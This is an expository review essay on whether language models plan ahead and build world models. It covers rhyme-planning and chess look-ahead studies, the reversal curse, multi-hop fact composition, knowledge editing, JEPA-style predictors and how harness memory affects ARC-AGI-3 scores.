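*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling prediction ahead planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

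Researchers tested open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-weight model did this consistently, and the smallest ones always chose "a". When the researchers amplified the features for "accountant" and similar words in sentences the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in some of the smaller models. In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line so that it led to that rhyme.

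In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest with a billion weights. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines that shared a rhyme, subtracted the average for a different rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. This changed the ending of one of Gemma 2's lines from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and let the model fill in the ending. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading up to that rhyme.

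These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers edited different places. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, copied the activations at the line break from one poem into a poem with a different rhyme. Of more than ten open models, only Gemma-3-27B then tended to use the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing the activations there had almost no effect. Those models kept attending to the last word of the first line. Many of Maar and colleagues' edits changed that word's activations, so those edits may have altered which rhyme the model had to match rather than a plan it had already made.

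Claude and Gemma-3-27B thus seem to choose a word in their own text in advance, and Claude at least also adjusts the words leading up to it. But this doesn't require them to work out how anything outside the text would respond to an action.

### Future moves inside a chess network

Chess requires looking ahead, because a sacrifice makes sense only if the player has foreseen what the opponent will do. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. Leela normally searches through many possible continuations, but the researchers left out the search and examined only the transformer that proposes moves. It receives the current board, with one token for each square, and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

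The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In many of them, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player's next move, the third in the sequence, wins. For each puzzle, the researchers changed the board slightly in a way that altered the network's choice of move. They then copied the activations for one square from the network's run on the altered board into its run on the original.

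In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million across all the heads, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, which shows that the network uses information about the future move. A probe could identify the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in a network with random weights.

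Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth move in a line of play and weak traces of the seventh. A search must also compare several lines, rather than follow only one. Cruz studied puzzles with two good lines of play. When he disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other, which suggests that it had evaluated both.

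A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of the same network ranked highest. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move highest but the final output was a different move. The network represented the future moves in these puzzles much as it did in those it solved. However, its last layers favoured safe moves, and 87 per cent of the puzzles called for a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe moves, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

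Together, these studies give the best evidence that a transformer can look ahead in a single pass. Leela's training was unusually favourable to learning this, though. The network learned to match the results of earlier searches through future moves, whereas a language model is mostly trained on what people wrote, without the alternatives they rejected. Leela also plays only one game, whose rules never change.

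### Simulating a world step by step

A more direct test is to give a model a state and an action and ask for the next state. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Ruoyao Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the properties of every object in a text game and an action, such as turning on a tap, and asked it to write out the new properties. When the step changed something, GPT-4 got the whole state right at most about 60 per cent of the time. If each step had that chance, a simulation would stay correct for ten steps less than 1 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did worse on changes that happen on their own, such as a cup filling under the running tap, than on the direct effects of an action. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

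A language model may also remember from its training text what taps do. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, removed that help by inventing worlds as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In their version, a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour, black or white, and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. Two colours and nine possible counts make 18 situations, so a rule is a table with 18 entries, and there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such rules.

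The researchers trained small networks on half of the rules. They showed each network eight successive grids produced by an unfamiliar rule and asked for the next eight, so the network had to infer the rule from the examples and apply it repeatedly. A standard image network got 96.3 per cent of the cells right but only 18.9 per cent of the sequences entirely right. Four standard transformers got between 25.8 and 85.6 per cent of the sequences entirely right, and the largest did worse than one with about a seventh as many weights. All of these networks were perfect when they had to learn only one rule, the Game of Life.

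The transformer struggled to connect each situation with its outcome because the two appear in different grids. Guo and Liu therefore gave each token the colours around its cell in the previous grid. This raised the share of sequences that the smallest transformer completed from 25.8 to 99.9 per cent. In a harder test, the network had to deduce a missing entry in the table from a regularity that all the rules share, and the same change raised its score from 5.3 to 73.2 per cent. So a transformer can infer a simple transition model and run it exactly, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach it to do so. As in the orbit experiment, the researchers who fixed the problem already knew how the world worked.

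### LeCun's case against writing token by token

Yann LeCun has made the accumulation of small errors into a general argument against language models. Suppose each token has a probability ε of being wrong, independently of the others, and no later token can put an error right. The probability that n tokens are all correct is then

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 after 100 tokens and about 0.00004 after 1,000. By this argument, a system that writes one token at a time can't carry out a long plan unless it almost never makes an error.

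The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to cluster in a few difficult places. Guo and Liu's image network had an accuracy of 96.3 per cent over 512 cells. If its errors had been independent, it would have produced a perfect sequence about four times in a billion, but it produced one nearly a fifth of the time. Models can also correct mistakes in their chain of thought, or fix a program they have written after a test run fails. Many tasks have more than one acceptable answer, so an unexpected token need not be an error.

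Performance on long tasks supports this reply. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Such a task can easily require 10,000 tokens. If errors were independent and every error were fatal, a model would need an error rate below 0.007 per cent per token to succeed half the time.

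METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimate is best read as a rough lower bound. It also refers to a 50 per cent success rate, and the time a person needs is a poor guide to how many separate steps a model has to get right. The estimate does not show that the model predicts ahead internally, because an agent that can run its code and read the error messages is using the world in place of an internal model, much as Brooks recommended.

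### A path that next-token training misses

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think LeCun's argument overlooks a deeper problem, which is that training may never teach a model to plan. A program that checks the model's output and goes back can help if the model has learned a good plan but sometimes makes mistakes while writing it out, but not if the model never learned to plan.

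Their example is like a city where five tram lines leave a central station and never branch or meet. The prompt lists every pair of neighbouring stops in random order and names a destination, and the model has to write the stops on the way there. Only the first choice is difficult. Ana would start at the destination and trace its line back to the station.

In next-token training, the model always sees the correct stops so far when it predicts the next one. After the first stop, it can find each answer by looking up the pair that begins with the previous stop. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Because the cheat works for every stop after the first, those stops no longer teach the model to trace a line. The model has to learn that from predicting the first stop, where training doesn't reward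 it for tracing only part of the line. The trained model picks a line at random and follows it without error, even when it leads to the wrong place.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that Bachmann and Nagarajan got this result with two versions of GPT-2 and with Mamba, which is not a transformer. None of the models beat chance, even with only two lines. Mamba's failure suggests that the training method causes the problem, not the transformer architecture.

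Other training methods can solve the problem. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a model succeeds on a small graph with two paths when it has to predict several tokens at once, because it can't rely on seeing the previous stop. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on a graph with five longer paths, but a model that also learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved it perfectly.

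*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested language models that can fill in an answer in any order. With five paths, these models came close to a perfect score by working backwards from the goal, while ordinary models stayed at about 20 per cent. In some training runs, however, the models never learned to work backwards.

The failure concerns what a model can work out before it writes anything. A model that first wrote the route backwards in its chain of thought could look up every stop. Reinforcement learning may also help, because it rewards whole answers and doesn't supply the correct stops along the way. Next-token training can leave a model with limited foresight, but it is less clear how often this problem remains in models that have had later training and can reason in text.

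### Predicting an encoding instead of a token

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a robot has to move a cup that it sees through a camera. An encoder h first turns the camera image x into a vector z = h(x). A predictor f then takes this vector and an action a, such as moving the arm left, and estimates the encoding of the next image. Training reduces the error

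‖f(h(xₜ), aₜ) − h(xₜ₊₁)‖²

When there are no actions to learn from, the system hides part of a video and predicts the encoding of that part. Either way, it never has to reproduce the image itself, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of a reflection on the cup.

This objective has an easy but useless solution. If the encoder turns every image into the same vector, the prediction is always right. Designers prevent this collapse by adding a rule, such as one that keeps the encodings of different images spread out.

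To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, such as the cup on a shelf. A search program generates many sequences of actions, runs the predictor on each, and chooses the sequence whose final predicted encoding is closest to the goal's. The robot can then carry out the first action, look again and repeat the search. This is very close to what Ana did with her bridges.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the best-known attempt to do this on real robots. It trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to learn the effects of actions. In two laboratories that had supplied none of this data, robot arms controlled by the system picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place 65 to 80 per cent of the time. For these tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so the system didn't have to find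 the whole plan itself.

Success at a task doesn't prove that a system predicts well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a learned model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let s be the true state, r(s) its encoding and F(s, a) the state that really follows action a. The first condition is

f(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a))

The system should get the same result whether it encodes the present and predicts the next encoding, or waits and encodes what happens. It should also give different states different encodings, because otherwise a collapsed model, which encodes every state the same way, would pass the first test.

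The researchers tested three systems on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn from rewards and could score well even though their predictions soon became inaccurate. They may keep some of their knowledge in the parts that choose actions, which would fit the proof that a capable agent's choices can encode a transition model. The third, a recent JEPA-style system called LeWM, plans entirely with its predictions, which weren't accurate enough for it to do well when it learned from images.

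In the pole task, predictions from images drifted away from the real motion within 0.6 seconds. Position was usually easy to read from the encodings, but speed was harder, since a single image doesn't show it. These are only three simple environments, but a system that can't predict a pole's motion for one second is unlikely to predict events over an hour in a more complex setting, such as a kitchen.

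### Language models that predict their own next state

V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, so much of the dispute between LeCun and the companies that build language models is about whether a transformer should learn from video or text, and what it should learn to predict. The two approaches can be combined.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, kept the tokens and added a second objective. Attention lets a transformer look up any earlier token whenever it needs to, so nothing forces it to keep a complete summary of the past in its latest vector. Their method, NextLat, trains a small extra network alongside the transformer. This network receives the transformer's final vector hₜ and the token that comes next, and has to predict the transformer's own next final vector:

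loss = token loss + λ₁ × error in the predicted vector + λ₂ × error in the token probabilities it implies

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each addition counts. To guard against collapse, training treats the real next vector as a fixed target, so the transformer can't make that vector easier to predict by making it less informative.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the transformer predicts tokens perfectly and the small network predicts vectors perfectly, each final vector must be a belief state, which contains everything in the text so far that helps to predict the rest. This is because the vector gives the probabilities for the next token, and the vector and that token together give the next vector. Repeating these two steps can generate the rest of the text without rereading the earlier text. If the tokens were turns in a taxi ride, the small network would be a transition model that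 takes a position and a turn and returns the new position.

Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee that a transformer will form belief states, although Shai and colleagues' small transformers did. Teoh and colleagues report that NextLat did better than ordinary training on tests of world modelling, reasoning, planning and language. Running the small network forward to draft several tokens at a time also made text generation up to 3.3 times faster. But NextLat uses these forward runs only to save time, whereas V-JEPA 2's search program tries out different actions and compares where they lead.

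## How knowledge is organised in a transformer's weights

Ana's plans also depend on facts that maps don't show, such as who works where. Suppose she hears one week that Teo Marsh runs the Blue Lantern café, and another week that the Blue Lantern is on Orrin Street. If her knowledge is organised, she can say who runs the Blue Lantern, even though the sentence she heard began with Teo's name. She can also say which street Teo works on, though nobody told her. And when she learns that the café has moved to Mill Lane, she stops looking for Teo on Orrin Street.

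Researchers can give a transformer the same three tests by training it on invented facts. With real facts, they can rarely be sure that the training text didn't already contain the answer in the form the test requires. Many of the best-known results date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that companies have since replaced, so it matters which results have held up.

### From the café to its owner

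Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. When questions kept that order, the largest GPT-3 got 50 per cent right if the name came first and 96.7 per cent if the description did. When questions reversed the order, it got almost nothing right and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding other facts, stated in both orders, to the training data made no difference.

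The training loss may explain this. The sentence "Teo Marsh runs the Blue Lantern" trains a model to predict the café from the name, but never the name from the café. Nothing in next-token training connects the two predictions, even though they are logically linked.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

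The basic result has held up in a newer model. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma 3, with 4 billion weights, still scored close to zero on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training. A small transformer also scored close to zero on the reverse of 200 facts it had seen in only one direction, even though it had seen 19,800 others in both. Larger models' training data probably contains most famous facts in both orders, which would hide the problem. But many facts appear only rarely, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even the whole internet wouldn't cover them all in both orders. They propose training on each text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact.

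Another remedy is to hide part of a sentence and train the model to restore it. With this method, Gemma got 45 per cent of the reversed celebrity facts right, and BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, got 86.4 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the training never required the model to restore the name that came first.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at the activations to see whether the model now had a single record that worked in both directions. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. The models seem to have stored the fact about Teo twice, once under his name and once under the café's. There might still be a more complicated link that a linear probe would miss.

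### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving details such as the person's birthday, university and employer. The researchers then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions. Models trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6 per cent. After this varied training, probes could recover almost all the facts about a person from the model's activations at that person's name. After training on a single biography, the facts depended on other words in the text as well. Such a model might need the sentence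 about Teo's birthday before it could produce the one about his café.

Training on varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about people who had only one. A model trained on questions and biographies together from the start could answer 86.6 per cent of new questions, even with one biography per person. The same architecture can therefore store the same fact in a usable or an almost useless form, depending on what else it is trained on and when.

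In a second paper from the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models could use facts they could retrieve. One model could give everyone's birth month perfectly. After 25,000 training examples, it still couldn't reliably say whether someone outside those examples was born in an even-numbered month, unless it wrote out the month first. On questions that required comparing items from a ranking of 100, such as universities, models did little better than guessing after 2.5 million examples. GPT-4 and Llama 3 also failed simple questions of this kind in May 2024.

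### Which street does Teo work on?

To answer this without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to connect Teo to the Blue Lantern and then the Blue Lantern to its street. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether the prompt made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall made it use its stored information about his mother. For certain kinds of question, both steps occurred in more than 80 per cent of prompts, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first. Larger models did better at the first step but not at the second.

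*Hopping Too Late* (2024) suggests a reason based on the order of the layers. A transformer's layers have different weights, and each runs only once per token, so if different groups of layers carry out the two steps, both groups must be able to retrieve facts. Suppose a model works out in layer 20 that Teo runs the Blue Lantern, but stores the café's address only in layer 10. It has found the café too late to look up the address. Claude 3.5 Haiku did get from Dallas to Texas to Austin, so this problem doesn't always arise.

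Planted facts give a stricter test. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could often combine a planted fact with one they already knew. A model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python could say who created Kevin's favourite language. But models failed to combine two planted facts learned separately, the kind of combination Ana made with Teo and the café. They succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document.

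Much longer training only partly helps. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues kept training transformers long after the models had memorised their facts. Like the clock-arithmetic network, these transformers eventually learned to answer new questions, including two-step ones. They could compare facts they had never used in a two-step example, but they still couldn't combine them. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the long training as connecting memorised facts to a reasoning path the model already has. If so, a new fact might need its own connection before the model could reason with it.

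A different architecture might remove the need for this. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so every stored fact is available again on the second pass. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that an ordinary transformer and a standard looped one both failed almost every question whose linking item, such as the Blue Lantern, appeared in no two-step training example. They then built a looped model that feeds the linking item into the second pass as if it were a word in the input. Two of its three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When the model was trained to predict every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

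Current commercial models do much better on facts they have already learned. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died, and allowed no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step ones, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4. It is therefore no longer true that language models can hardly combine stored facts without written reasoning. But these facts are well known and may have appeared in thousands of contexts in the training data. The results don't show that a model could do the same with two facts that had each appeared there only once.

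### When the facts are in the prompt

Several of these failures disappear when the facts are in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 could reverse a statement in its prompt, and the models that failed to combine two planted facts succeeded when the prompt contained both. In a prompt, a question about the café comes after the whole sentence about Teo, so attention can reach his name directly. A model recalling the fact from its weights can get from the café to Teo only if training has created that link.

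Even so, combining facts isn't always easier when they are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later paper in the series, gave models seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last was a question about a birth year that required both kinds of sentence to answer. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored only about 50 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for chance, and most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had far less training than commercial ones, but the result shows that models also have to learn to combine facts in a prompt.

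### Moving the café

Companies would like to correct a single fact without retraining a whole model. Editing methods try to make the model give a new answer by changing its weights slightly, in this case that the Blue Lantern café is on Mill Lane. If the model's knowledge were organised, the edited model would also place Teo on Mill Lane and stop recommending the café to people looking for lunch on Orrin Street.

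*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the changes to other facts that should follow from an edit, and introduces a benchmark for them. The leading editing methods often changed the target fact but not the facts that followed from it. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

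Edits can also change facts they were not meant to change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces these side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's activations, which may not match the connections a person would draw. Editing the Blue Lantern's location might also change the location the model gives for an unrelated café with a similar representation.

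These failures might come from the model or from the method of editing. A surgeon who altered a few of Ana's synapses so that she said "Mill Lane" might not change her beliefs about Teo either. But separate storage would explain part of the problem. If a model has one entry for Teo's café and another for the café's owner, we shouldn't expect an edit to the first to change the second. People also sometimes fail to update related beliefs, like the readers who kept blaming the paint for the warehouse fire.

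### A shape that nobody taught

So far, the model's memory looks like a card index, with each fact on its own card. Researchers call this associative memory. If each item u has a vector Φ(u), and a matrix W records which items belong together, the model scores v as an answer to u by computing

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The vectors can be random, since they only serve to find the right card. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe a different kind of memory, in which the simplest score is

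score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Here the vectors themselves hold the knowledge. Items that are close in the network of facts get similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training.

The main task is a variant of the tram puzzle that models trained on next-token prediction failed when the lines were listed in the prompt. Here, the model has to memorise a single tram network of up to 50,000 stops. In some training examples, it gets a stop and has to name a neighbouring one. In others, it gets the last stop on a line and has to name the first stop after the central station, which may be up to ten steps away. The second kind covers only 75 per cent of the lines, and the test uses the rest. On some networks, the model named the right first stop for every test line.

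That should be extremely hard with a card index, for the same reason as in the original puzzle. The model would have to trace the line back without writing anything down, and training doesn't reward partial progress. The number of possible sequences of look-ups grows exponentially with the length of the line. When the researchers fixed the vectors at random values, which forced the model to use a card index, it failed.

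When the vectors were free to change, the last stop on each line ended up closer to the first stop on its own line than to the first stops on other lines. The model could then solve the puzzle in one step by choosing the first stop most similar to the last. The model can use this representational space to answer questions about lines it has only seen one link at a time.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out the obvious explanations for why it forms:

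- The questions about whole lines don't create it, because it also appears in models trained only on neighbouring stops.
- Lack of room for a card index doesn't force it. The same small networks can memorise the links with fixed random vectors.
- It isn't easier to find. In one small example, a card index formed after two training steps and the geometry after about 100.
- It isn't much more compact either. For networks as sparse as these, a card index takes at most about twice as much information.

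Part of the answer may lie in a table A that has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring stops and a 0 for every other pair. An eigenvector of A gives each stop a number such that adding up the numbers of a stop's neighbours always gives λ times its own number. Multiplying A by itself ℓ times counts the routes of ℓ steps, and for an eigenvector e,

Aˡe = λˡe

After ten steps, a pattern with λ = 2 is 1,024 times its original size, while one with λ = 1 hasn't grown. The patterns with the largest λ therefore describe how distant parts of the network are connected. A very simple two-layer neural network, trained only on neighbours, settled on a few of these patterns. Transformers seem to favour them too, though less clearly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why even the simple neural network does this, or why a transformer that already has a working card index also builds a geometry.

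The result doesn't contradict the reversal curse, because on the large networks the model succeeded only when the training data gave each link in both directions. Also, an invented composer and his symphony have no connection to the other invented celebrities, so there is no larger shape to find, whereas every tram stop belongs to a line. It is less clear whether ordinary knowledge forms shapes like this, because the experiments used small and medium-sized transformers, made-up symbols and mostly one kind of network. Such a geometry could make facts harder to edit, since moving one may disturb its neighbours.

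### Animals before canaries

The same mathematics can produce categories within categories. Suppose a network learns three features for each of four living things. One feature is common to all four, one is shared by the canary and the salmon or by the oak and the rose, and one is unique. Counting shared features gives this table:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
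| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The strongest pattern, with λ = 7, is what the canary, salmon, oak and rose all have in common. The next strongest, with λ = 3, separates the animals from the plants. The patterns that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose have λ = 1. A network that gives more weight to strong patterns will therefore put the canary near the salmon and far from the oak, even though nobody gave it the category "animal".

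Noroozizadeh and colleagues credit Andrew Saxe and colleagues with proving that two-layer networks learn patterns of this kind. However, the strongest patterns dominate only if these networks are narrow or training stops early. The proof shows how a hierarchy can arise from separate facts, but a language model has many more layers and much messier data.

### Two skulls

A network can also give perfect answers while its knowledge is badly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second from random weights, in the standard way, to copy the first one's picture.

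The two networks produce identical-looking pictures in different ways. Because the input is just a position, what each neuron does can also be drawn as a picture. The Picbreeder network establishes left–right symmetry in its early layers, then adds the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the mouth open or one eye wink, whereas such changes in the copy only distort the skull.

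Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one idea, and entangled because changing one feature also changes others. They suspect that standard training tends to produce such representations, including in large models. One reason may be the order of learning. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found a skull, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may learn arithmetic separately for arithmetic problems and for calculus.

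GPT-3's arithmetic is at best suggestive evidence that language models store one skill as several separate methods. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three attempts out of three, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 can add both. It might have one general method for adding, or separate methods that now all work, and we can't tell which from its answers. Even GPT-3's mistake doesn't prove that it had two methods, since a single method might have received a poor representation of the geese. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) formally states the general point that two representations can match in everything anyone observes and still differ once someone intervenes.

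To test whether the hypothesis applies to transformers, researchers would need to disable the mechanism that adds pencils and see whether the model could still add geese. Some existing work comes close to this test, with mixed results. Othello-GPT's many local versions of one rule look fractured, as do the two separate entries for a fact and its reverse, and the side effects of editing look like entanglement. On the other hand, the clock-arithmetic network eventually replaced its memorised answers with one general method, and a single swap of France for China changed Claude's answers to several questions.

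None of these studies compares two transformers that give the same answers but are organised differently inside, as the skull experiment did with its networks. Researchers could teach both models of such a pair that the Blue Lantern has moved and see which one also updates Teo's location. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most damage where training data is scarce, so a fractured model could still score very well on familiar questions.

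## Behaviour in unfamiliar games and on open problems

Outsiders can't probe the leading AI companies' best models, so they have to judge them by their behaviour. That can be misleading, as it was with the taxi network, which gave incoherent directions despite containing a good map. Behaviour is better evidence when a system has to quickly learn rules it can't have seen before.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

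François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how skilled it is at any one task. With enough practice games or hand-written rules, developers can make a program almost arbitrarily good at Go, but its skill is then little evidence of how well it would learn a different game. A fair comparison must account for what each system knew at the start and how much practice it needed.

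The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies this idea to games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. To avoid rewarding general knowledge, the designers use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They assume only that the player understands basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals.

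*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of these games, FT09. Some of the coloured tiles in the grid have small patterns, which are clues to which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. If Ana played FT09, she might click on a few tiles, see that only some respond, and guess that the patterns mean something. She could then test her guess by setting the tiles around one pattern. Later levels have new layouts, so remembering where she clicked wouldn't help her, but understanding the clues would.

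Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed it. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that every human can. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes:

score for a level = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the number that a typical successful player needed. An agent that takes twice as many actions as that player gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completed only the first of five levels, as quickly as people do, would score about 7 per cent. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score, so a model can do as much of it as it likes.

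### What the agent remembers between moves

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent (as rescored in April). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another in September.

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that passes each grid to the model, sends its move to the game and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. This would make a game harder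 to learn, because the model could lose track of why it had made its earlier moves.

OpenAI tried keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI was advertising its own software, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also suggest that these methods help. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the company's own methods for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations.

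TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that Astra's 99.9 per cent shouldn't be compared with the 7.8 per cent that Sol scored in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. But the headline gives the harness too much credit. Sol had much the same two aids in OpenAI's test and still scored only 38.3 per cent, on public games that are easier than the ones Astra played. ARC Prize says the adapter manages memory and doesn't supply rules or search for a solution. Both of Astra's scores come from the same weights, and the gap between them measures how much the model loses when it has to reduce its thinking to notes.

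It is less clear which part of the memory helps. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The model should produce little private reasoning at that setting, so keeping a fuller record of the game may matter more than keeping the reasoning, although its visible replies can also contain reasoning. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives separate scores for these two aids.

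Newer models show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news article, reports results that the foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
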